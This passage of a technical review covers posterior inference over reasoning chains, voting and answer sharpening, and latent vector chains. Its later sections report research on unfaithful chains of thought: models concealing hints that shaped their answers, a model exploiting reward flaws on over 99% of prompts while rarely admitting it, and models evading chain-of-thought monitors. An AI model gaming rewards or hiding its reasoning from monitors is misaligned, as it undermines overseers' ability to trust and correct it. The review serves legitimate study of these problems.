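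To measure the gap, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, and its test loss rose during training. They then kept the generative model fixed and refitted the recognition network on the test images. With the refitted network, the test loss barely rose during training, so most of the overfitting was in the recognition network.

They remedy this by training the recognition network on a mixture of real images and images drawn from the generating model. This lowered the test loss from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per dimension on black-and-white digits and from 4.592 to 4.572 on CIFAR-10.

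### From images to questions

A recognition network takes the whole image as input, so the posterior for a new image is well defined, and further optimization can bring the approximation closer to it. The same is true of a chain sampler that takes both the question X and the answer Y, and all three gaps apply to it. But if a sampler takes only X, its target p(Z|X,Y) still depends on Y, which is not in its input. Its error on a new question therefore includes the effect of the missing answer, and measuring the rest of the error requires refitting the sampler with the correct answer.

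The approximation gap should matter less for text than for images. A language model has a separate next-token distribution after every prefix, so a large enough one can represent almost any distribution over chains for a single question. Imperfect optimization may matter more. In PosteriorBench, each sampler handled only one prompt, so there was nothing to amortize, yet none got close to the posterior with little compute.

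Zhang and colleagues' remedy can be adapted directly to a sampler that takes X and Y. If the base model writes a chain and then an answer, the chain is an exact posterior sample given that answer, even if the answer is wrong. The base model can therefore generate unlimited training data, even from unlabeled questions. The same procedure would teach a question-only sampler nothing new, because chains pooled over the base model's own answers follow the prior.

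### New chains and new questions

Studies of GFlowNet generalization mostly test whether a sampler trained on part of a space assigns the right probabilities to the rest. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, used a space of 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colors, which is small enough to compute a sampler's exact distribution. They hid about 10% of the graphs by choosing some with at least six nodes and removing everything that could grow from them.

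Networks trained directly on the true flows generalized well to the hidden graphs. They sometimes matched the target better than a GFlowNet that could visit the whole space. The test favored these networks somewhat, because the true flows were calculated from all the graphs, including the hidden ones. In another experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio shuffled the rewards among the graphs. The resulting policy was harder to learn than the original but easier than random numbers, so the network was also using regularities in how graphs grow.

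Training on graphs from a fixed distribution, instead of the sampler's own output, sometimes made the learned distribution badly wrong. The rewards implied by the network's flows stayed reasonable, even on hidden graphs, so a network can score objects well and still sample them in the wrong proportions. In simpler tests with sequences and grids, training on a fixed distribution worked adequately.

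Training that covers most of a space can still fail if the data systematically omit something. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) shows this with sets of a fixed size, where each item has a utility and the log reward is the sum of the utilities. Training never adds item 1, but if each set has three of 32 items, 90.6% of all sets can still be reached. In an experiment with about this coverage, the GFlowNet failed to learn the target because it had no information about item 1's utility. A sampler that occasionally chose items at random succeeded. Similarly, a chain sampler would not learn how to handle subtraction from any number of addition problems.

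Da Silva and colleagues also prove the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for GFlowNets, which guarantee an error below the worst possible value. They calculated these for small tasks, such as building sets and short sequences, using 30,000 independent trajectories. Another of their bounds has an error term that grows with the maximum length times the logarithm of the number of choices per step. For a chain of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that product is over 1,000. Unless the target is close to uniform, the bound would need millions of sampled chains to guarantee anything useful.

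Small errors also accumulate along a chain. *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?* (Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies how violations of detailed balance affect the final distribution. For text, the forward KL of a whole chain is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each token. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens and 10 over 1,000.

All these graph and set experiments keep the reward function fixed, so they correspond to new chains for a familiar question. A new question has a new reward, which the sampler must infer from the wording. The evidence on new questions consists of accuracy scores, such as those Hu and colleagues report on longer sums and Zhou and colleagues report outside their training domains. These scores do not measure how far the sampler's distribution is from the posterior.

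*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) considers two ways a task can be new. Its prompts contain worked chains of thought, all generated under a shared latent variable that describes the task. The components of this variable can take familiar values in new combinations, or a constant can multiply all the values. For arithmetic, these shifts might correspond to familiar operations in a new order and to numbers ten times larger than any in training. The worked chains also come from the new task, so they give the model evidence of what has changed, whereas Hu and colleagues' sampler gets a single question with no examples.

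### Averaging, sampling and voting

Even with a perfect sampler, the benefit of averaging depends on how one uses the average. An answer drawn from the averaged distribution is correct exactly as often as an answer sampled after a single chain. In the three-chain example, with chains drawn from the prior, both are correct 36% of the time.

Averaging improves probability forecasts. In the same example, it raises the log-probability of the right answer from an average of −1.18 to −1.02. This gain applies if the output is a probability, but averaging does not by itself make a sampled answer more accurate.

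One way to raise accuracy is to choose the most probable answer after averaging over reasoning chains. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates this answer by sampling several chains and returning the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes it as the simplest and most widely used way to explore several lines of reasoning at test time.

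Voting amplifies the model's tendency toward its most common answer. With two possible answers and independent chains, a majority vote over 11 chains is right about 75% of the time if each chain is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With more possible answers, 40% can be enough. For example, if the other 60% is divided equally among six wrong answers, a large enough vote is almost always right.

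Chains sampled for one question are independent draws, so this calculation applies to each question separately but not to a benchmark's average accuracy. Suppose a single chain has a 90% chance of being right on each question in half the benchmark and a 30% chance on each question in the other half, for an average of 60%. With two possible answers, a majority vote over 11 chains gets nearly all of the first half right but only 8% of the second. Its average accuracy is 54%, which is worse than a single chain's.

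This may help explain why voting helped TRICE much more on GSM8K, where wrong answers can be many different numbers, than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks offer only a few options. Voting also added little on Hu and colleagues' film reviews, which have only two labels. As questions become less familiar, the right answer is less often the most common one, so voting may help least on the questions where users most need help.

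### Sharpening answers instead of chains

Voting works poorly when the answer is a program or a proof, because two correct answers rarely match word for word. Karan and Du's method avoids voting by sharpening the distribution over complete texts, each containing both the chain and the answer. Different chains that lead to the same answer therefore compete for probability.

Suppose 60 chains, each with probability 0.01, lead to the right answer, and four chains, each with probability 0.1, lead to the same wrong answer. The right answer has total probability 0.60. Squaring the probabilities of the chains and renormalizing reduces this to 0.13, while squaring the totals for the two answers and renormalizing raises it to 0.69.

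Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore sharpen the answer distribution, a method they call marginal sharpening. Writing m(Y|X) for the probability of an answer averaged over the base model's chains, the target is

p_K(Y|X) = m(Y|X)^K / Σ m(Y′|X)^K, summed over all answers Y′

K = 1 gives ordinary model averaging, and as K grows, the target concentrates on the most probable answer. The table shows the probability of the right answer in three cases.

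| K | Right answer 60%, one rival | Right answer 40%, one rival | Right answer 40%, six equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

When K is a whole number, m(Y|X)^K equals the expected product of the answer's probabilities after each of K independently drawn chains. The algorithm samples K chains and writes one shared answer, choosing each token according to the product of its probabilities after each chain. It can also use several groups of K chains and give more weight to groups that fit the answer so far.

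With a single group, the procedure is closer to a majority vote than to its stated target. If each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative 0.001, each additional chain for an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 999, so the procedure nearly always returns the majority answer. On a question where 60% of chains lead to the right answer, 11 chains would produce it about 75% of the time, while the exact target with K = 11 would produce it 99% of the time.

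The results are consistent with this explanation. The table compares one sampled chain with two ways of using 32 chains. Marginal sharpening here uses eight groups of four chains.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one chain | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |
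| Qwen3-8B, one chain | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, marginal sharpening | 92.8 | 86.0 | 34.9 |

On mathematics, where software can recognize equivalent answers, voting was slightly better. On the two programming benchmarks, sharpening was better, though HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and sharpening led by just one of them with the larger model. Sharpening whole texts with Qwen3-4B gave 89.0% on HumanEval+ and 30.3% on LiveCodeBench but took far longer. With the longest responses, it took 115 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, compared with three minutes for marginal sharpening.

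Some of the gain from using 32 chains may have little to do with averaging. All the responses had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-4B's single-chain accuracy on MATH-500 was 29.2% with a limit of 2,048, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 80.6% with a limit of 8,192. Many of Qwen3-4B's chains presumably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Losing some chains this way matters much less when there are 32.

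Marginal sharpening also does not combine equivalent programs. It adds up the probabilities of all chains that lead to the same string, but it counts different strings separately even when they implement the same algorithm. Suppose a correct algorithm has 100 equally likely versions with a total probability of 0.6, and a wrong program has a single version with probability 0.4. Squaring each string's probability and renormalizing leaves the correct algorithm with about 2%. In practice, the shared context may lead the chains to similar code, which would reduce this problem.

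### A question-only sampler for images

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested both the sampler and the averaging on benchmarks outside the training set. They first fine-tuned the vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B on worked solutions to questions about images. They kept each fine-tuned model fixed as the base model and trained a copy of it as the sampler q(Z|X), using 3,000 examples and a version of Hu and colleagues' loss.

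The chains were about 1,000 tokens long, so computing a reward after every token would have taken too much compute. Sun and colleagues computed it after every eighth token and interpolated between these values. They also discarded any sampled chain whose reward was too low compared with that of a reference chain from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o. The cutoff became stricter over the first 50 steps.

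This filter prevented the sampler from drifting into meaningless text. However, a balance loss lowers the probability of an overproduced chain by training on it, so it cannot correct a chain that the filter removes before the update. The sampler may therefore be useful without being close to the posterior.

For a new question, the sampler generates several chains, and the base model answers after each. Bayesian inference over N latent rationales (BiN) then picks an answer, scoring each by the base model's joint probability of chain and answer, divided by their combined length and averaged over the samples.

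This rule differs from the model average. The chains already come from q, so each should contribute only the probability of the answer given that chain. Including the chain's own probability counts likely chains twice, and with long chains that factor dominates. If the average log-probability per token of two 1,000-token chains differs by 0.01, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000, and dividing each probability by the chain's length hardly changes this. Taken literally, the rule usually returns the answer from the most probable chain. If the code averages log-probabilities per token, chains get similar weights and the rule behaves more like a vote.

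Sun and colleagues compare BiN with best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In the table, MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects.

| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original model | 60.3 | 26.1 | 46.6 |
| 3B, fine-tuned on solutions | 58.7 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
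| 3B, fine-tuned, with BiN | 59.4 | 35.2 | 45.0 |
| 3B, trained sampler, best-of-N | 57.1 | 21.2 | 44.7 |
| 3B, trained sampler, BiN | 63.2 | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| 7B, original model | 63.7 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on solutions | 62.7 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| 7B, fine-tuned, with BiN | 64.4 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| 7B, trained sampler, best-of-N | 62.2 | 26.5 | 47.3 |
| 7B, trained sampler, BiN | 68.4 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

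BiN added between 0.2 and 1.9 points to the fine-tuned models. Replacing the fine-tuned model's chains with the trained sampler's added another 3.3 to 4.8 points. Most of the improvement came from better chains rather than from combining them, as in Hu and colleagues' film review ablation. The 7B result on MathVerse is uncertain because the paper gives it as 43.3% in two places and 39.7% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the sampler added 0.8 points there.

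BiN's lead over best-of-N looks much larger, but best-of-N is a poor baseline. It did worse than the original model in all six comparisons, so a model's confidence was a bad guide to choosing an answer. A majority vote would be a more informative comparison. Accuracy rose with the number of chains, but a vote would probably show the same trend.

The gains extended to most of the other benchmarks. On MMVet, a test of general visual abilities, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 74.2% for the 7B model and from 61.4% to 69.6% for the 3B model. But on MathVision, which has problems from real competitions, accuracy fell by 0.5 points for both models. Sun and colleagues blame the diagrams, which are varied and often handwritten or low-resolution, because one misreading can spoil a long chain of reasoning. If so, the chains would share the same misreading, and averaging over them could not correct it.

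*Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a question-only sampler with a GFlowNet objective. The reward combines the log-probability of the answer with a measure of how well the model's internal representation matches the image of the correct option. The stated target is proportional to the exponential of this reward and omits the base model's prior over chains, which takes the approach further from the posterior. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on out-of-domain mathematics and science questions, but gains from training on such a reward are not evidence for posterior inference under the base model.

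### Whether a Bayesian average is an ensemble

Minka and Domingos each objected in 2000 to crediting Bayesian averaging with the benefits of combining models, arguing that it behaves more like choosing one. The weights in a Bayesian average represent uncertainty about which single model is correct, and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. If one model's log-probability is higher by 0.05 per example, 200 examples favor it by about 22,000 to one. This happens even if both models are wrong and an equal mixture would predict better.

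That concentration does not occur for Hu and colleagues' chains, because each question has its own chain, inferred from only one answer. In the three-chain example, observing the answer changes the odds between any two chains by a factor of at most 4.5. Sun and colleagues' rule can still cause concentration, because small differences in token probability accumulate over a long chain as they would over many examples.

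The objection still applies to explanations of the gains from voting. A Bayesian average assumes that one unknown chain produced the answer, and weights each chain by its probability. But a vote succeeds whenever the right answer is the most common one, whether or not the chains are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. An improvement from voting is therefore weak evidence that the sampler has learned a posterior.

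Bayesian averaging can also make predictions worse when the inputs change, as Izmailov and colleagues showed in 2021 for averages over a network's weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, the images contain no information about the weights attached to it, so those weights are as uncertain in the posterior as in the prior. When a corrupted test image has that pixel lit, these arbitrary weights add noise to the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk them toward zero.

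A chain sampler with one fixed set of weights avoids this failure. But it cannot represent uncertainty about those weights, so its chains may agree on a question where it has generalized badly. Voting can still give the right answer when many chains are wrong, provided their wrong answers are scattered. If they make the same mistake, such as leaving out the last number in a long sum, voting makes the wrong answer more certain.

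### Inference done afresh

Optimizing separately for each new input, instead of amortizing, removes the amortization and generalization gaps if the optimization succeeds. For images, the extra time can be modest. Zhang and colleagues used their autoencoders to compress images and compared per-image optimization with their better-trained recognition network. Seven gradient steps per digit matched that network's compression but took 117% more time than running a network alone. On CIFAR-10, eight steps took 46% more time. For a fixed number of steps, starting from the better-trained network gave the best compression.

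For a new question whose answer is not given, exact inference under a fixed base model returns the prior. More computation therefore helps only if it has a different target, such as a sharpened distribution, or produces new evidence by checking a proposed answer.

*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own draft as the evidence. The latent variable is a set of 64 vectors, which a decoder turns into a written solution. The decoder can look back only 64 tokens, so any longer-range plan has to go through the vectors. The system fits the vectors directly to each text with 16 gradient steps, both in training and at test time, instead of using a recognition network.

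On a new problem, the system fits the vectors to the question and writes a solution. It then refits the vectors to both the question and that solution, and writes another. After 30 rounds, it keeps the solution with the highest likelihood. The model has 0.2 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 385,000 worked examples based on GSM8K. The other two benchmarks in the table test out-of-domain arithmetic word problems.

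| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought training, 3B model | 22.70 | 27.25 | 50.20 |
| Latent vectors, one round | 25.93 | 47.37 | 63.00 |
| Latent vectors, 30 rounds | 31.54 | 51.50 | 68.00 |

The extra rounds added 5.6 points on GSM8K and 4.1 and 5.0 on the out-of-domain tests, so the benefit of fresh inference largely carried over to differently worded problems. The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than the model's size suggests. That model also trained from scratch on the same data, which is very little for three billion parameters.

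It is also unclear how much the refitting contributed. Thirty rounds produce 30 candidate solutions, and choosing the most likely of 30 independent samples, or taking a vote among them, might give a similar gain. Refitting to a wrong draft also moves the vectors toward values that best explain the mistake. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood is a good guide to correctness only when the training solutions are good. With noisy data, they expect likely solutions to reflect common errors, and they suggest adding a learned verifier or an external check, such as a code compiler.

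## What the intermediate texts reveal

Hu and colleagues list the interpretability of language models' reasoning among the research areas that their kind of training could help, but a chain that leads to the right answer is not necessarily the reason for that answer. The reward for a chain is p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z), so a chain scores well if it is probable text after the question and makes the right answer probable. Neither factor depends on whether the chain is true or whether it matches the computation that produces the answer inside the network. The first factor is the probability that the base model writes a sentence, which can be very different from the probability that the sentence is correct.

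One of Hu and colleagues' arithmetic errors shows that every step in a chain can be true without being a step the problem requires. For 8 + 5 − 1 − 4 + 5, the sampler wrote 8 + 5 = 13, 13 − 1 = 12, 12 + 4 = 16 and 16 − 4 = 12. Each line is correct, but the chain adds 4 where it should subtract it, then subtracts the 4 it just added and never adds the final 5. Hu and colleagues suspect that the base model gives chains with such small slips the same high reward as correct ones. Because later steps use the calculator's results, a reader can still find exactly where the answer went wrong.

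### What the prior contributes

The prior keeps chains close to ordinary text. For two chains, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is

π(Z1)/π(Z2) = [p(Z1|X)/p(Z2|X)] · [p(Y|X,Z1)/p(Y|X,Z2)]

Suppose the base model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 after an ordinary sentence. A string of nonsense can at most double that probability. If the base model is a million times less likely to write the nonsense, the posterior still favors the ordinary sentence by at least 500,000 to one. On a hard question, the likelihood can increase by a much larger factor. If an ordinary chain leads to the right answer once in a million attempts, a strange text that makes the answer certain is just as probable under the posterior, even if the base model is a million times less likely to write it.

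Reward maximization weakens the prior further, because a KL penalty with coefficient β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, doubling the likelihood multiplies a chain's weight by 2^20, or about a million, which cancels the difference in prior probability in the first example. Without a penalty, the target does not favor readable text.

Reasoning models trained mainly on whether their answers are right sometimes become hard to read. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions, mixed languages within a chain. Rewarding a later model for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance. Jose compared 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). All but the Claude models often wrote passages that neither people nor AI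 monitors could follow, then gave a readable answer. Legibility was worse on harder questions, as the ratio above would suggest, though leftover habits from training could also explain it. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its chains, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have contributed to the answers.

However, probable text can still be uninformative, and the prior favors stock phrases over specific ones. Suppose the base model writes an accurate reason with probability 0.002 and a vague phrase with probability 0.02, then gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after the accurate reason and 0.70 after the vague phrase. The joint probabilities are 0.0019 and 0.014, so an exact posterior sampler writes the vague phrase about seven times as often.

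### Reasons for "subjective" and "objective"

Hu and colleagues trained their film review sampler on 50 labels, then listed the reasons it wrote most often for the test sentences. They grouped the reasons by the sentence's true label, which the sampler was not given. Each reason completes the prompt "This review is".

| Objective sentences | Share (%) | Subjective sentences | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
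| about a factual event | 11.45 | about a movie review | 26.21 |
| describing a factual event | 10.23 | about the movie experience | 26.17 |
| based on a factual statement | 9.47 | about the movie | 7.60 |
| about a historical event | 8.77 | describing a movie review | 3.44 |
| about a movie review | 7.41 | about the movie review | 2.31 |
| based on facts | 5.64 | based on a fictional story | 2.30 |
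| about a factual statement | 4.61 | describing the movie experience | 2.01 |

All the sentences in this dataset are about films, and the prompt calls each one a movie review. The reason "about a movie review", taken literally, therefore does not distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones. Yet it is the most common reason given for subjective sentences, and it also appears for 7.41% of the objective ones.

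The phrase can still work as a code for the label. If the two labels are equally common, someone who saw only "about a movie review" and guessed "subjective" would be right 26.21/(26.21 + 7.41), or 78%, of the time. "About the movie experience" is a stronger signal. It isn't among the top seven reasons for objective sentences, so its share there is at most 4.61%, and the same guess would be right at least 85% of the time.

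Training can produce such a code without anyone intending it. The sampler generates a phrase from the sentence, and the base model predicts a label from the phrase. Any two phrases can serve as the code if both are probable text and the base model assigns a higher probability to a different label after each. Much of the classification may then happen in the sampler, with the phrase passing the result to the base model. The phrase reads like a reason partly because the prompt continues with "so it is", which presents whatever comes before it as a premise.

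The sampler's phrase "about a movie review" may be a clumsy description of a real difference between the subjective and objective sentences. Pang and Lee, who built the dataset in 2004, took the subjective sentences from review snippets on Rotten Tomatoes and the objective ones from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database, so the phrase is quite close to how the subjective sentences got their label. One of Hu and colleagues' examples praises an actor's performance, which is about the movie as a viewer experiences it, while their objective example describes a stepfather and his stepson in the plot.

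The reasons for objective sentences are harder to defend because they describe the plot of an invented story as a factual or even historical event. A reader who trusted them would learn the right label but believe something false about the film.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the phrase works as a code or as a reason, but two tests would help. One is to reword the phrase, for example by replacing "about the movie experience" with "about what the film is like to watch". If the base model uses the meaning, its label probabilities should barely change. The other is to attach the phrase to a different sentence, which would show how much the label depends on the phrase and how much on the sentence.

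### When reasons hurt

Similar empty reasons appear in a larger experiment that Zhu, Xu and colleagues report in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025). They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without a written reason before each answer. They used GPT-3.5 to write the reasons and kept only those that led to the right answer. This is rejection sampling, so the training reasons were roughly samples from GPT-3.5's posterior over reasons, given the right answer.

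Adding reasons raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues replaced each reason with a meaningless placeholder sequence of the same length, the harm disappeared. The content of the reasons therefore caused the harm, not the extra tokens or the changed format.

They also examined 100 questions that the model trained with reasons got wrong and the model trained on answers alone got right. The reason was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. For example, when asked what kind of answer "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" requires, the model generated the reason that the question was about the position Willie Davis played, and classified the answer as an entity. The dataset's label was "human beings". The reason "about a movie review" was similarly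 empty, but it came with a correct answer.

Only two of the 100 answers contradicted the reason written before them. This consistency is some evidence that the reason affects the answer, and it makes many errors easy to spot. But the two would also agree if the model chose its answer first and then wrote a reason to match.

Several chains together can be more informative than any one of them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and treated the share that agreed as the model's confidence. On 12 of the 18 tasks, training with reasons brought confidence closer to accuracy than training on answers alone did. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap shrank from about 51 percentage points to 6.

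### Before and after the answer

A sampler that takes both X and Y generates its chain with the answer already fixed. Given a wrong answer, it should generate a fluent chain for that answer too, because the posterior is as well defined for a wrong answer as for the right one. In the three-chain example, the evidence about which answer is right is in the normalizers, 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, which a reader can't see from a single chain.

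Such a chain is a rationalization in the ordinary sense, though it need not be wrong. A teacher who knows the answer can still write a valid proof, but the reader has to check it because its existence is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

A sampler that takes only X writes its chain before the answer appears, but its training data may still contain rationalizations, such as the film review seeds, which the base model wrote when given the label. Learning from a teacher that was given the answer can also make a student's chains sound more confident than its accuracy warrants.

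The chain comes before the answer in the text, but the model may not compute them in that order, because it may have enough information to answer as soon as it has read the question. In that case p(Y|X,Z) is nearly the same for every chain, so the posterior over chains is nearly the prior, and the objective does little to connect the text to the answer. A chain is therefore the weakest evidence of why the model gave its answer when the question is easy.

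Chains are more trustworthy when the model needs them to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes chains that rationalize from chains that carry out a computation. When a task was hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the chain. The calculator chains are a simple example of such necessary steps, but the five-token film reasons are not, since supervised fine-tuning with 50 labels did at least as well without any reason.

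### Hints that chains leave out

Researchers can plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always (A), or suggested a particular answer in the prompt. On 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36% as the models followed the bias. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

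Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

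A model was trained in six settings where a flaw in the reward let it score highly without solving the task. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers made the chains more faithful at first, but the faithfulness rate leveled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

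Even an exact posterior sampler would probably leave the hint out. Suppose one in 50 of the base model's solutions would mention such a hint. Suppose also that the hinted answer is 95% probable after a solution that argues for it without mentioning the hint, and 99% probable after one that mentions it. Conditioning on the answer then changes the odds of a mention from 1:49 to about 1:47. Ordinary solutions in the training data don't say where their author got the answer, and the likelihood barely shifts the sampler away from that pattern. The calculation doesn't explain how these particular models work, since they were trained differently, but it does mean that approximating the posterior more closely wouldn't fix unfaithful chains.

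The hints in these tests give the model an answer it can copy, so it doesn't need the chain to find one. We would expect the chain to be least faithful in that situation. The rates also cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. The tests show that a plausible chain can omit the decisive cause, but they don't measure how often this happens on ordinary mathematics problems.

### Chains made of vectors

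Some newer systems do not produce readable reasoning chains. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before choosing the next word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the basic scheme, in which the model skips choosing a word at each intermediate step and feeds its last internal vector, sometimes transformed, back in as the next input. After K such steps, it writes the answer as usual.

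Two early systems of this kind are Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces the written steps with vectors a few at a time during training. CODI, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, trains the model to match the internal vectors of a teacher that writes its steps out. Both use a number of steps that is fixed in advance for each dataset, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

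These vectors are far from random. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) followed them from step to step and found that CODI's settle toward a stable pattern while Coconut's spread apart. This shows how a chain moves but not what the model is reasoning about, because a regular path can carry any content or none.

In *ReGuLaR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train vector chains using the framework of a variational autoencoder. They turn each sentence of a written solution into an image, which a vision network compresses into a target vector. The language model receives only the question and its own earlier vectors, and learns to produce a normal distribution close to that target. *ReGuLaR* calls the model's distribution the posterior and the one computed from the written solution the prior. In this report's terms, the posterior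 is closer to a question-only sampler, and the prior is closer to a teacher that has access to the solution.

With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ReGuLaR averaged 45.6% accuracy on four sets of arithmetic word problems in about three steps, compared with 41.7% in 4.7 steps for the best earlier method. Without the term that ties the vectors to the written solution, accuracy fell to 13.1%, below the 24.6% of a baseline with no intermediate steps.

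Little of a ReGuLaR chain can be turned back into words. During training, each vector is used to predict one randomly chosen token from its sentence, without access to the tokens before it, so at best the predictions match how often each token occurs in the sentence. Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies could not distinguish "6 − 4 = 2" from "6 − 2 = 4", which contain the same tokens. When answering a question, the system decodes a single token from each vector, and only to check whether to stop.

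*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Hu and colleagues' loss to chains of vectors. The reward adds a score for a correct answer to the answer's average probability per token, then multiplies the sum by exp(−0.03 · T) for a chain of T steps. An extra step therefore raises the reward only if it increases that sum by more than about 3%. With the same Llama model, the method averaged 59.7% on three datasets in 1.91 steps, compared with 55.6% in 2.04 steps for ReGuLaR.

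This reward omits the base model's prior over chains. For text of limited length, the reward still defines a proper target because the number of possible texts is finite. But vectors can be arbitrarily long, and Llama models rescale them internally, so making a vector a thousand times longer hardly changes its effect on the answer. The reward therefore doesn't shrink as vectors get longer, and its total over all vectors is infinite, so no probability distribution can match it. Other parts of training presumably keep the vectors in a usable range. One of them is a separate loss that ties the model to written solutions, but removing it only lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 59.3% and lengthened chains from 1.91 to 2.75 steps. At least in this system, accuracy hardly depends on keeping the vectors close to anything a person wrote.

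Zou and colleagues do not decode their vectors into words. They measure the entropy of the sampler's distribution and treat higher entropy, up to a point, as a sign of richer information, although pure noise would also have high entropy.

### What a vector chain leaves open

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a posterior over chains. The researchers collect several written solutions that reach the right answer, compress each into six vectors, and train a network to sample new sets of six vectors. A frozen language model then writes the answer. Their method covers more right answers in 512 attempts than the earlier vector methods they tested, and its answer distribution is closer to that of the model that writes out its steps.

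One of their ablations tests how much the chain determines the answer. They compared drawing a new vector chain for each of the 512 attempts with reusing one chain for all of them. If the chain largely determined the answer, reusing it should sharply reduce the share of problems solved at least once. That share fell only from 54.7% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 39.8% to 38.5% on harder mathematics. Most of the variety in answers evidently came from the language model's sampling after the chain, so even a perfect translation of the vectors into words would leave much of the answer unexplained.

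In another test, Kim and colleagues took two correct written solutions of the same length to the same problem and averaged their word vectors position by position. Nobody could read the result as text, but the model answered correctly from it 99.99% of the time. When the second solution came from a different problem, accuracy was 44.33%. So a chain can be useful without corresponding to any particular sequence of words.

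The gain from vectors is mostly in length. The table compares results on GSM8K.

| System | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuLaR | 1 billion | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Latent Thought Flow | 1 billion | 37.1 | 3.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, vectors | 0.1 billion | 40.5 | 6 |
| Kim and colleagues, written chains | 0.1 billion | 47.5 | about 27 |

The training procedures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but a small model that writes short calculations did better than any of the vector systems. Zou and colleagues report 15.7% for written chains, but that baseline relied on prompting and wrote about 120 tokens per question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors make oversight harder. They note that written chains can also be unfaithful, but a monitor can still read them.

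### Statements with probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, one of Hu's coauthors, hopes to make latent variables more readable than free text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The latent variables would be statements, each with a probability of being true. They expect that more computation would bring these probabilities closer to the exact Bayesian ones, making the system more reliable as it grew. In 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the idea.

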